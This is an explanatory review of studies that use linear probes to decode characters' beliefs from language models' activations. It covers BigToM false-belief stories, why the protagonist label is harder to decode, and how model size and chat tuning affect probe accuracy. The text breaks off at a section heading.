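# How model size, instruction tuning and preference training affect the decodability of characters' beliefs in language models

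## How a probe reads a character's belief from a model's activations

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to recognize that another person's beliefs may be wrong. Psychologists have long tested it in young children. Computer scientists have recently given similar tests to large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of writing.

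Most of this work scores the models' answers, but a smaller body of research looks at what happens inside a model while it processes a story. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier (in most studies logistic regression) trained to predict a label from the model's activations. A label's decodability is the probe's accuracy on examples outside its training set. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied this method to characters' beliefs and found that a probe can sometimes recover what a character believes from a model that answers questions about that character wrongly. Later studies compared decodability across model sizes and stages of training, partly to find out where such representations come from.

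### The false-belief task and BigToM

The classic test is the false-belief task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in a 1985 study. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the toy when she comes back. A child who answers "in the box" has followed the events but has reported where the toy is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

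The classic stories are a poor test for language models because the models' training text may include them or close variants. Models that pass them also often fail after trivial changes. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) therefore generated new stories in bulk for *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. Their dataset, BigToM, starts from a causal template, a list of slots for the parts of a story: the setting, what the character wants, what she perceives, what she believes, an event that changes the situation, and whether she notices the event. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot, and the researchers assembled the sentences into stories. They filled 200 templates and drew 25 conditions from each, for a total of 5,000 test items.

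In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy with something else, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two versions that differ only in their endings. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap, so she correctly believes that the pitcher contains almond milk. In the false-belief version, she does not see it and still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk.

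The question that follows offers two answers, oat milk or almond milk. BigToM calls this task Forward Belief because the model must infer the character's belief from what she perceives. Two other tasks ask the model to predict her next action (Forward Action) or infer her belief from her action (Backward Belief). Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also answers the matching true-belief question correctly. A model that missed the swap would answer "oat milk" both times, so it would be right for the wrong reason when the character doesn't see the swap.

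Two of the researchers checked 100 of the templates and gave them a median rating of 5 out of 5 for testing the intended behaviour. About 3% of the stories contain common-sense errors, and many have similar sentence structures. The similarity is probably the bigger problem for probing. In the published examples, the sentence about what the character noticed comes last, and the two versions often differ by little more than a negation ("sees", "does not see"). A classifier could learn to detect that difference without detecting anything about beliefs.

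### Activations, heads and the logistic probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in this research are transformers, a type of neural network that processes tokens through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. In Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The numbers the network computes as it processes a text are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training.

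Each layer contains several attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, the heads of layer l change the residual stream x as follows:

x_(l+1) = x_l + Σ_h Q_h · Att_h(P_h · x_l)

P_h projects the residual stream into the smaller space of head h, Att_h brings in information from other token positions, and Q_h maps the result back to full size before the network adds it to the stream. The formula leaves out the feed-forward block, which also adds its output in every layer. A researcher can therefore attach a probe to one head or to the whole residual stream. A probe on a head shows where in the network a piece of information is located, while a probe on the stream can use everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added up to that layer, so the two probes' accuracies are not directly comparable.

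To build a probe for beliefs, Zhu and colleagues gave the model a story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They asked no question and gave no instruction. They recorded the activations at the last token, which is the one position that comes after both the story and the whole statement. They then fitted a logistic regression to these recordings:

p = σ(v · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

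Here x is the vector of activations, v is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label is "true". Training adjusts v and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe predicts "true" where v · x + b is above zero and "false" where it is below. The boundary is a hyperplane, the flat surface where v · x + b equals zero. If some hyperplane puts all the "true" examples on one side and all the "false" ones on the other, the two classes are linearly separable.

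A probe on a vector with thousands of entries has thousands of free parameters, so a high score may not be meaningful. The probe can, for example, memorise which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. The standard safeguard is a control task, in which researchers scramble the labels and retrain the probe to see whether it still does well, which would mean it is fitting noise.

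"Belief" also has an unrelated meaning in this literature. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) probes for "belief states", which are probabilities over the hidden states of a random process that generates the text, with no character involved.

### From base model to tuned model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns only to predict text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question or follow it with more questions. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses.

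Many models next go through preference training, which uses judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the result, such as the answer to a math problem. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

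Models called "chat" can differ in their post-training. The chat versions of Llama-2 went through SFT and then RLHF, while a model labelled Pythia-6.9B-chat had only SFT, according to *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024). A base model and its chat version have the same architecture and size, so a difference in decodability between them must come from post-training. If a character's belief is already decodable in the base model, pretraining was enough to make it so.

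### What the two labels require

Each pair of story and statement gets two labels. The oracle label records whether the statement is true in the story, and the protagonist label records whether the character would agree with it. Zhu and colleagues pair both statements with both versions of each story, so all four combinations of labels occur.

This design affects what a linear probe can do. Let s be 1 if the statement names the new state (almond milk) and 0 if it names the old one (oat milk). Let w be 1 if the character witnessed the change and 0 if she did not.

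| Story | Statement | s | w | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | 0 | 1 | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | 1 | 0 | true | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | 0 | 0 | false | true |

The oracle label equals s in every row, and what Noor saw makes no difference to it. The protagonist label is true exactly when s and w agree. (Bortoletto and colleagues slip at this point in one passage, where an unwitnessed swap leaves Noor believing in the almond milk.)

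Suppose that a model's activations contained s and w as two separate quantities and nothing else of relevance. A linear probe would then compute a score αs + βw + b and predict "true" when the score is positive. To get the protagonist label right in all four rows it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- s = 1, w = 1, label true: α + β + b > 0
- s = 0, w = 0, label true: b > 0
- s = 1, w = 0, label false: α + b < 0
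- s = 0, w = 1, label false: β + b < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives α + β + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives α + β + 2b < 0. They cannot both hold, so no choice of α, β and b works. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem in negated form. On a plane with s and w as axes, the "true" cases sit at two opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners.

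Such a probe can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. This limit applies to each story separately, so other information about the story does not help as long as s and w contribute additively to the activations.

If the model has already computed the product sw and stored it as a further quantity, the score ½ − s − w + 2sw is +½ in the two "true" rows and −½ in the two "false" ones, and a flat boundary separates them perfectly. The model has to compute the product itself because this takes a nonlinear step, which a linear probe cannot perform.

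The protagonist label is therefore harder to decode than the oracle label. For the oracle label, the activations only need to reflect whether the statement matches the end of the story. For the protagonist label, they must also reflect what the character saw and combine the two. Some gap in accuracy is expected even if the network has no tendency to favour the actual events over the character's belief.

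### What Zhu and colleagues found

Zhu and colleagues worked with Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, two tuned models of about seven billion parameters each. They trained a separate probe on every attention head in every layer, using BigToM stories outside the benchmark's test set. They fitted probes to the oracle and protagonist labels separately, then to both combined as a single label with four values. For Mistral on the Forward Belief task, the best heads reached the following accuracies, averaged over 100 random training-validation splits.

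| Label | Random guessing | Best head, all stories | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Protagonist | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both at once (four values) | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Probes for the oracle label were accurate on many heads in all but the first layers. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, and the ten best heads were all in layer 10. The main text reports "over 80%" accuracy for these ten heads, slightly above the average over repeated splits. The oracle label was also easier to decode in DeepSeek.

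The paper's appendix tests whether the best heads exceed 75% accuracy. This happens to be the highest accuracy a linear probe can reach from separate s and w, so exceeding it is much more informative than exceeding 50%. The ten best protagonist heads do exceed 75% after correction for multiple tests, but only narrowly. If the four versions of each story count equally, an average of 78.3% implies that the probe gets all four right in at least 13% of stories, and the true share may not be much higher. The confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2% also looks narrower than it should be, because the 100 splits all draw on the same pool of stories.

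The four-valued result only weakly supports Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that single heads encode the two perspectives "in conjunction". Each of the four values corresponds to one row of the table above, and hence to one pair of s and w. These pairs form the corners of a square, and a four-way linear classifier can pick out each corner without a product term because each is the farthest point in some direction. A head that carried s and w separately could therefore score 100% on the four-valued label, but no more than 75% on the protagonist label. Only the two-valued protagonist probe therefore supports the claim that heads compute a combination of s and w.

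A combination of features can show up in the activations even if it serves no purpose. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, ran probes for XORs of unrelated features and found that language models seem to represent combinations with no evident use. One explanation in the discussion under the post is interference. If a network represents one feature slightly differently depending on whether another is present, and does so consistently, a probe in a high-dimensional space can exploit the difference. Other participants got weaker results, including one who reached over 90% on the separate features but no more than 75% on their XOR. A control task with scrambled labels would not rule out interference, because the signal is real, though it might not represent what Noor believes.

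Some low accuracies in the study also need care because, as Bortoletto and colleagues noticed, the published code raises every accuracy below 50% to 50%. Probes on early layers can do worse than chance because they overfit. The discussion under Marks's post suggests why this lowers accuracy so much on small datasets: if statements with a certain word happen to be true more often in the training part, they are false more often in the test part. The four-row design could make this worse wherever versions of one story are in both parts, since a linear probe that fits three of the rows must get the fourth wrong.

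Zhu and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall. They conclude that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form. A simpler possibility is that the nonlinear probe itself computes the combination from s and w. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a linear probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable. Its failure does not show that the information is absent. A tuned model may therefore have a higher probe accuracy than its base version without holding more information about the character, because tuning may only have put the same information into a form that a linear probe can decode.

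The study could not show whether size or tuning matters, because both models are the same size and both had already been tuned, with no base version for comparison. Comparing Mistral with DeepSeek does not help, since they differ in training data and much else. Bortoletto and colleagues, who call the study a preliminary step, add that it did not control for possible confounds or vary the prompt. They compared twelve models, all from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, to try to fill these gaps.

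### Information that is available and information that is used

High probe accuracy on new examples shows that someone with access to the activations can extract the information with a simple rule. It doesn't show that the network uses the information to produce an answer, and the Mistral results give reason to doubt that it does. On Forward Belief questions, the model chose the right option in 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief stories. With two options, 33% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so in false-belief stories the model was mostly giving the actual state of the world as the character's belief.

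Some of those errors come from the answer format. In one false-belief story, a cat crushes a cook's tomatoes while he isn't looking. Mistral picked the letter of the wrong option, but then wrote that the cook believes the tomatoes are ripe, although they are really crushed. The scoring counts this as a failure to attribute the false belief.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene on the activations and see how the output changes. Zhu and colleagues did this by steering the model, pushing the activations of the 16 most informative heads along a chosen direction while it produced its answer. Random directions had little effect. The direction from the protagonist probe, which best predicts the character's belief, also had little effect, leaving Mistral's false-belief accuracy at 30%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger oracle signal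 masked it.

The direction that the four-way probe associates with "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" did work. Using it doubled Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 33% to 66%, but lowered its true-belief accuracy from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. The direction also raised Mistral's false-belief score on ToMi, an older benchmark with different stories, from 63.8% to 71.0%, and left its general knowledge scores unchanged.

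The heads that Zhu and colleagues steered do affect answers, but it is less clear that the direction stands for a belief. It corresponds to the fourth row of the table, where the character did not see the change and the statement names the old state, so the push could work by adding "she did not see it" to the activations. Zhu and colleagues found that the direction responds strongly to the words describing the character's aims and first actions, the event, and whether she noticed it. A model would use all of these to infer her belief, so they would stand out whether the direction stands for the belief or only for her not having seen the change. The DeepSeek results are another reason for caution. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% and its true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, but the share of stories with both versions right barely moved, from 37% to 38%. That looks more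 like a shift towards the old state as the default answer than like better tracking of what characters know.

Summaries of the work tend to overstate its results. A textbook-style review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), infers from the probes that the models keep the two perspectives apart and can appreciate that another person's belief differs from their own. The probe accuracies support the claim that both labels can be decoded to some degree, the protagonist's much less well than the oracle's, but they don't support the claim that the models appreciate the difference.

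Studies of other tasks show that a probe can decode information whose removal does not reduce a model's accuracy. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder variants of the task. Accuracy on long-distance pairs fell by about 97 percentage points when the researchers blocked the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. These networks have only two layers with one head each, so the result does not establish how often this happens in large models. Further interventions also suggested that the depth directions help steer attention earlier in the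 computation, so the networks may still use them.

A probe for truth shows a similar mismatch in a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks the probe's direction down into many smaller features and switches groups of them off. The features that aligned best with the probe did not have the most influence on the model's answers. Switching off features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were flipped answers in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone.

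A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, changing the activations at some middle-layer positions affects the count, even though probes read the count poorly there. At some final-layer positions, probes read the count well but changes have no effect. Low probe accuracy for the protagonist label therefore doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the character's belief. Testing whether a model uses the belief in stories like Noor's calls for interventions designed to separate belief from reality, a problem that *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) addresses in newer models.

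## Model size: twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models compared

Bortoletto and colleagues probed twelve models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The models were already old when the final paper came out in November 2025, because the study began as a 2024 workshop paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*. The study is still a standard reference on the effect of size. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, cites it for the claim that larger models have better and more reliable belief representations.

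### One probe per layer

Llama-2, from Meta, comes in three sizes, each with a base and a chat version. Pythia is a series of research models whose training text is public and older than BigToM, so that text cannot contain BigToM's stories. Llama-2 came out after BigToM, so its training text might contain them.

| Base model | Tuned version also probed | Training tokens | Length of residual stream vector | Layers |
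|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | none | 300 billion | 512 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | none | 300 billion | 1,024 | 24 |
| Pythia-1B | none | 300 billion | 2,048 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | SFT | 300 billion | 4,096 | 32 |
| Pythia-12B | none | 300 billion | 5,120 | 36 |
| Llama-2-7B | SFT and RLHF | 2 trillion | 4,096 | 32 |
| Llama-2-13B | SFT and RLHF | 2 trillion | 5,120 | 40 |
| Llama-2-70B | SFT and RLHF | 2 trillion | 8,192 | 80 |

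Bortoletto and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token. At each layer, they fitted one logistic regression for the oracle label and another for the protagonist label. They chose the residual stream over single attention heads partly because the model computes its answer from that stream.

Each probe trained for at most 1,000 iterations with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The penalty was fairly weak (an inverse strength of 10) and the same for all models, but it constrains a probe less when activations have large values, because the probe then needs only small weights. The paper mentions no rescaling to correct for this. It also reports a single random seed, whereas Zhu and colleagues averaged over 100 splits of the data.

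The paper gives the test statement in two forms. An illustration in the main text uses "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", as in the earlier study, but the sample prompts in the appendix use "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk." With the second wording, the protagonist label is whether the whole sentence is true. The label would therefore be decodable from a model that represents the truth of sentences in general, even if the model did not treat beliefs specially.

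Bortoletto and colleagues compared model sizes using each model's most accurate layer. This favours deeper models, because Llama-2-70B has 80 layers that could score high by chance and Pythia-70M has only six. With 200 test examples, for instance, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 80 equally good layers would score about 8 points too high on average, and the best of six about 4 points. Neighbouring layers have very similar activations, so the real bias is probably smaller.

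### Accuracy by size and layer

The oracle label is easy to decode at every model size. Accuracy approaches 100% within the first layers, sooner in larger models. Even Pythia-70M reaches 95%, so larger models can improve on it only slightly.

For the protagonist label, by contrast, accuracy in most of the models is very low in the early layers and rises in the middle ones. This makes sense because the label depends on both the statement's meaning and what Noor saw, and a network has to compute each before it can combine them.

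Accuracy on the protagonist label generally rises with size. The paper reports about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. It has no table of probe accuracies, but a plot of the best layers shows the gain from tuning at each Llama-2 size (20.0, 11.2 and 5.0 points). The best accuracies below are estimated from these gains and the plot's axes and fitted lines, and could be off by a point or two.

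| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base | 62% | 72% | 87% |
| Llama-2 chat | 82% | 83% | 92% |

The "around 80%" in the text therefore fits the chat version of Llama-2-13B better than the base version. Pythia-12B is a base model, so it is fairer to compare it with the base Llama model's 72%, which makes the gap between the two families at this size about 12 points rather than 20.

Among the base models, only Llama-2-70B clearly exceeds 75%, the highest accuracy a linear probe can reach if the activations hold what the statement names and what the character saw only as separate facts. The smaller Llama-2 models' 62% and 72% are still some evidence that the activations combine the two facts, because without a combination, logistic regression on perfectly balanced examples would learn nothing and score 50%. However, these scores are much weaker evidence than Llama-2-70B's 87%.

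The models' answers show a similar jump. Bortoletto and colleagues also gave the models BigToM's multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two options. On Forward Belief, Llama-2-70B answered correctly for both versions of a story 78% of the time, compared with 35% for Llama-2-13B and 44% for Llama-2-7B.

The 44% probably doesn't mean that the smallest of the three understood more than the middle one. Llama-2-7B and the three largest Pythia base models all score exactly 44% on true-belief questions, on false-belief questions and on both together, in all three BigToM tasks. A model that always picked the same letter would produce this pattern if the correct answers to both versions of each story had the same letter. Always picking the other letter would give 56%, and Llama-2-7B-chat scores 56%, 56% and 55% on Forward Belief. Requiring correct answers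 to both versions normally catches a model that ignores the story, but not if those answers have the same letter. The smaller models' answers therefore provide very little evidence of what the models represent, so probes have a real advantage here.

### The scaling fits

Bortoletto and colleagues report that the best accuracy grows logarithmically with size in base models, so each doubling of the parameter count adds the same number of points. They report linear growth in the chat versions of Llama-2, where each additional billion parameters adds the same number of points. The reported fits are very close, with an R² (the share of the variation explained by the fit) of 0.98 for base Llama-2, 1.0 for chat Llama-2 and 0.96 for base Pythia.

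Each Llama-2 fit uses three points to estimate a line's two parameters. This leaves only one degree of freedom, so a high R² is easy to get. For example, a logarithmic fit would have an R² of at least 0.93 if the 13B model's accuracy were anywhere from the 7B model's value to halfway between the 7B and 70B values.

A logarithmic curve fitted to the approximate accuracies above has an R² of about 0.98 for the chat models, which is as good as the logarithmic fit that the paper accepts for the base models. The claim that tuned models follow a different law therefore depends on the difference between an R² of 0.98 and one of 1.0 over three data points, each from a single seed. For the base models, the logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line, which has an R² of about 0.90, but this difference depends mainly on the 13B model's accuracy.

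The logarithmic curve and the straight line describe the models tested but are of no use for predicting the accuracy of larger ones. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which the curve would reach at about 230 billion parameters and the line at about 120 billion.

The Pythia fit has only five data points, and most of its logarithmic rise is below chance. Its vertical axis runs from about 20% to 60%, with the smallest model far below 50% even at its best layer. In that range, higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that the activations contain more information. If every value below 50% counted as 50%, the rise from 70 million to 12 billion parameters would shrink to about 10 percentage points.

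### Size and training data

Llama-2 models were pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as the Pythia models, and Bortoletto and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between the families. The data fit that explanation but can't separate the effect of token count from other differences, because the families also differ in the kind of text they were trained on and in details of architecture.

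Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so Llama-2-7B took about four times as much compute as Pythia-12B despite being smaller. The two models have nearly the same best accuracy, at 62% and 60%. More training text can apparently make up for fewer parameters, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B comes close to OLMo 2 13B, a newer open model of similar size, in answering questions about true-belief stories but not false-belief stories. Parameter count alone can't explain the gap on false-belief stories.

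Models within one family are trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text does not affect comparisons between them. In the size series, the protagonist label is easier to decode from larger models. These models also take more compute to train, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more training compute.

### Accuracies below chance

A probe that has learned nothing useful should score about 50% on balanced labels. Accuracies of 20% or 30% need an explanation, because reversing the probe's predictions would raise them to 80% or 70%.

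Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the dip in the early layers to overfitting. They suggest that the first layers mix individual token representations in ways that create spurious features, and that the probes overfit to these features, often within the first ten iterations. When they cut training to fewer than ten iterations for Llama-2-7B-chat, the probes scored at chance. They expect that choosing the number of iterations separately for each probe would flatten the dip, but they considered this too resource-intensive for the purposes of the study.

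Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they published the low values unchanged. This was the better choice, because clipping the values to 50% removes a clue they contain.

Overfitting alone can't explain accuracy far below 50%. A probe that memorises noise scores about 50% on new examples, because its predictions are unrelated to their labels. The paper's control with scrambled labels shows this, as those probes stay at chance throughout. A probe scores far below 50% only if it learns a rule that holds in the training data but is systematically reversed in the test data.

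The four-row design could produce such a reversal, because each statement appears once with each version of the story, with opposite protagonist labels. In the early layers, the activation at the last token probably reflects mainly the words of the statement, which are the same in both cases. If one case is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that memorises the label "true" for this story's almond milk statement will be wrong on the test example.

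Let q be the share of test examples whose counterpart is in the training data. A probe that memorises perfectly gets all of these wrong and guesses on the rest:

accuracy on the protagonist label = ½(1 − q)

If a random 80% of the examples went into training, q would be about 0.8 and the accuracy about 10%. After only a few iterations, the probe would not have memorised anything and would score near 50%, as it did in the check with Llama-2-7B-chat.

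The paper doesn't specify whether all versions of a story stayed on the same side of the split, so this remains a conjecture, but it has an important consequence. The oracle label is the same for both occurrences of a statement, so memorising would help there:

accuracy on the oracle label = ½(1 + q)

With q at 0.8, this gives 90% without any understanding of the story, so part of Pythia-70M's 95% could come from memorised statements. The protagonist accuracies would be biased the other way, understating what the activations contain, most of all in small models. The rise across the Pythia sizes might then show a weak but genuine signal coming to outweigh a memorised rule. Repeating the analysis with whole stories held out would show whether this is so.

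### Scrambled labels and fewer dimensions

Larger models have longer activation vectors, so a probe on them has more weights to adjust and could score higher even if the model represented beliefs no better. Bortoletto and colleagues mention up to 16,385 parameters for a probe on Llama-2-70B. The formula for logistic regression gives about half as many, 8,192 weights and one constant, but the concern is the same.

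In all the models, probes scored at chance on the control task, which used scrambled protagonist labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task. The Llama-2 probes were therefore generally selective, but the Pythia probes' accuracy was, according to the paper, too low to allow for selectivity, so the Pythia half of the size comparison should carry less weight.

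This result rules out some errors in the procedure, such as a test set that lets any probe score well. It does not support the paper's conclusion that wide probes are unable to memorise. If each example gets a random label, the training data does not predict the test labels, so even a probe with unlimited capacity would score 50%.

Most of these probes could memorise their entire training set. BigToM has 200 templates, each with two versions of two statements, for a total of 800 examples. A hyperplane in a space with d dimensions can produce any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are specially arranged, and every model except Pythia-70M has more than 800 dimensions. A more demanding control would give each statement a random label and keep that label wherever the statement occurs. Memorising would then improve accuracy on the test data too, so the control would detect it.

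The other control reduces the width directly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the labels. Bortoletto and colleagues projected the activations onto the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 of these directions, omitting 1,000 for models with shorter vectors, and trained new probes on the projections. They generally recovered most of the original accuracy with a small number of components. With 100 or 1,000 components, probes on scrambled labels again scored at chance.

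This is better evidence against the idea that the extra weights alone explain the high accuracies. If a probe on 100 numbers does nearly as well as one on 8,192, the probe doesn't need thousands of weights to find the label, and the relevant information lies in directions where the activations vary a lot. The most informative comparison would use the same number of components for every model, so that a 7B and a 70B model had probes of equal size. The paper plots each model's curves separately and doesn't make this comparison in the text.

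Neither control shows what information the probe uses. If the probe relied on a shallow regularity present in both the training and the test stories, its accuracy would survive the projection and disappear when the labels are scrambled, just as it would if the probe relied on a real representation of belief. In BigToM, one such regularity is the combination of a negation ("does not see") with a statement that matches the beginning of the story. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the representations are "structured" rather than spurious. The controls are evidence of structure, in the sense that a real and fairly low-dimensional pattern exists, but they don't distinguish a belief from a cue that always accompanies it. The study's tests with reworded prompts, in which accuracy on the protagonist label often falls, address this question more directly.

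### An earlier comparison with brain recordings

Two years earlier, the neuroscientists Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) had looked at model size in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*. They started from recordings of single neurons in people listening to false-belief stories. Of 212 neurons in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people, 49 (23%) responded differently depending on whether a character's belief was true or false. The researchers then looked for similar units in Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 40 billion parameters.

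The study used 38 pairs of short stories. In one false-belief story, Ned photographs an apple on a tree and leaves, unaware that the wind then blows the apple to the ground. In the matching true-belief story, he sees it fall. The same question follows both stories. The researchers averaged each unit's activation over the words of the question and tested whether it differed between true-belief and false-belief stories.

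In models with at least 12 billion parameters, an average of 3.9% of units in the most responsive layer passed the test, compared with 0.6% in models with 7 billion or fewer. The highest share was 6.3%, in layer 25 of Falcon-40B, which had no responsive units up to layer 8. The responsive units were in the middle and upper layers of the other models too, which agrees with the layer profile Bortoletto and colleagues found for the protagonist label.

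The test's false-positive rate is probably well below the 5% of unresponsive units that would normally pass at a significance threshold of 0.05. The test ignores the pairing of the stories, so differences between pairs make it harder for a unit to pass. The researchers' control, in which they shuffled the words of each story, is therefore a fairer baseline for these percentages. Only the large models had significantly more responsive units with intact stories than with shuffled ones.

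Jamali and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on all the units of a layer. They repeated the analysis with 100 splits and kept both stories of a pair on the same side of each split, which prevents leakage between paired examples. They averaged the results over all layers of a model, which avoids picking a layer that did well by chance.

| | 7B and smaller | 12B and larger |
|---|---|---|
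| Responsive units in the best layer | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Decoding accuracy, average over layers | 67% | 75% |

Falcon-40B had the highest decoding accuracy, 81%. With shuffled stories, the average decoding accuracy across all models fell to 55%. Larger models also answered more accurately. In false-belief stories, the models' answers were 52% accurate on average, barely above guessing, and the best model, LLaMA-33B, reached 69%.

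The label in this study is less demanding than the protagonist label. It records only whether the character's belief is true or false, so a probe needs to detect whether Ned saw the apple fall, not where he thinks it is. In some pairs, detecting that something happened is enough. For example, a wallet falls off a counter in one false-belief story, while no one touches the wallet in its counterpart. Shuffling the words makes it unlikely that single words explain the result, but phrases such as "is unaware that" could still explain it, because shuffling breaks them up too. The 2025 review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* rightly treats the study as only potentially suggestive evidence.

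The size comparison also fails to separate size from tuning. All six models with 12 billion or more parameters were fine-tuned, including Falcon-40B-Instruct and several LLaMA models tuned for chat or reasoning. Of the seven smaller Falcon, LLaMA and Pythia models, four were base models, as were the three GPT-2 models. Tuning could account for the 8-point difference between large and small models, since Bortoletto and colleagues found a gain of 20 points from the base to the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Their comparison among base models is therefore better evidence on size, despite its problems with the split.

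### GridToM and newer models

Later studies have extended probing to other kinds of models, but they have not varied size. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed two models that take both video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short animations of two coloured triangles moving between three rooms, each with a written description. The yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room itself. The white triangle later moves to the purple room. The yellow triangle sees the move and has a true belief if it has left its door open, but still believes that the white triangle is in the red room if it has closed the door.

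Li and colleagues trained a probe on every attention head and found many heads, from the middle layers to the last, that separated the protagonist's correct and incorrect beliefs. They present the accuracies as heat maps, so it is hard to compare the two models numerically. Of the 148 examples, 37 were used for validation. With so few validation examples, if several hundred heads carried no information and their errors were independent, the best of them would still reach about 75% accuracy by chance.

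The examples for false-belief stories also make the probe's task easier than it sounds. The positive examples show the animation from the protagonist's point of view, with everything behind the closed door hidden, while the negative ones show the full scene. A probe could tell them apart by whether part of the scene is missing. Shifting the activations of the most accurate heads along the probe's direction improved the models' answers, so these heads affect the answers, but this doesn't establish what they represent.

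The answers in the same study suggest that good false-belief scores in large models are not reliable evidence of understanding. Given only the text, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly and none of the true-belief ones. It evidently answered as if the character had missed the move in every story.

*CoSToM* (2026) decodes beliefs, desires and intentions from dialogues using a far more powerful decoder than a logistic probe. It copies an activation from one layer into a second copy of the same language model, which then answers a question about the speaker's mental state. This decoder can do a good deal of reasoning itself. Its success shows that the activation contains enough information to infer the mental state, but its accuracy can't be compared with a linear probe's, and a larger model would also mean a larger decoder.

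As of early December 2026, no replication of the size series on newer open models had been found. Recent work has looked for the mechanism within one or two models. For example, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports its main analyses on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and only selected ones on Gemma-2-27B-it. Both models are tuned, but they come from different families, so differences between them could not be attributed to size.

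## Base and chat versions of the same models

Comparing a base model with its chat version avoids most of the problems of comparing models of different sizes. Both versions have the same pretraining, number of layers and vector length, so their probes have the same number of weights and the same number of layers on which to score well by luck. Bortoletto and colleagues studied four such pairs: Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Pythia-6.9B.

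### How large the gains are

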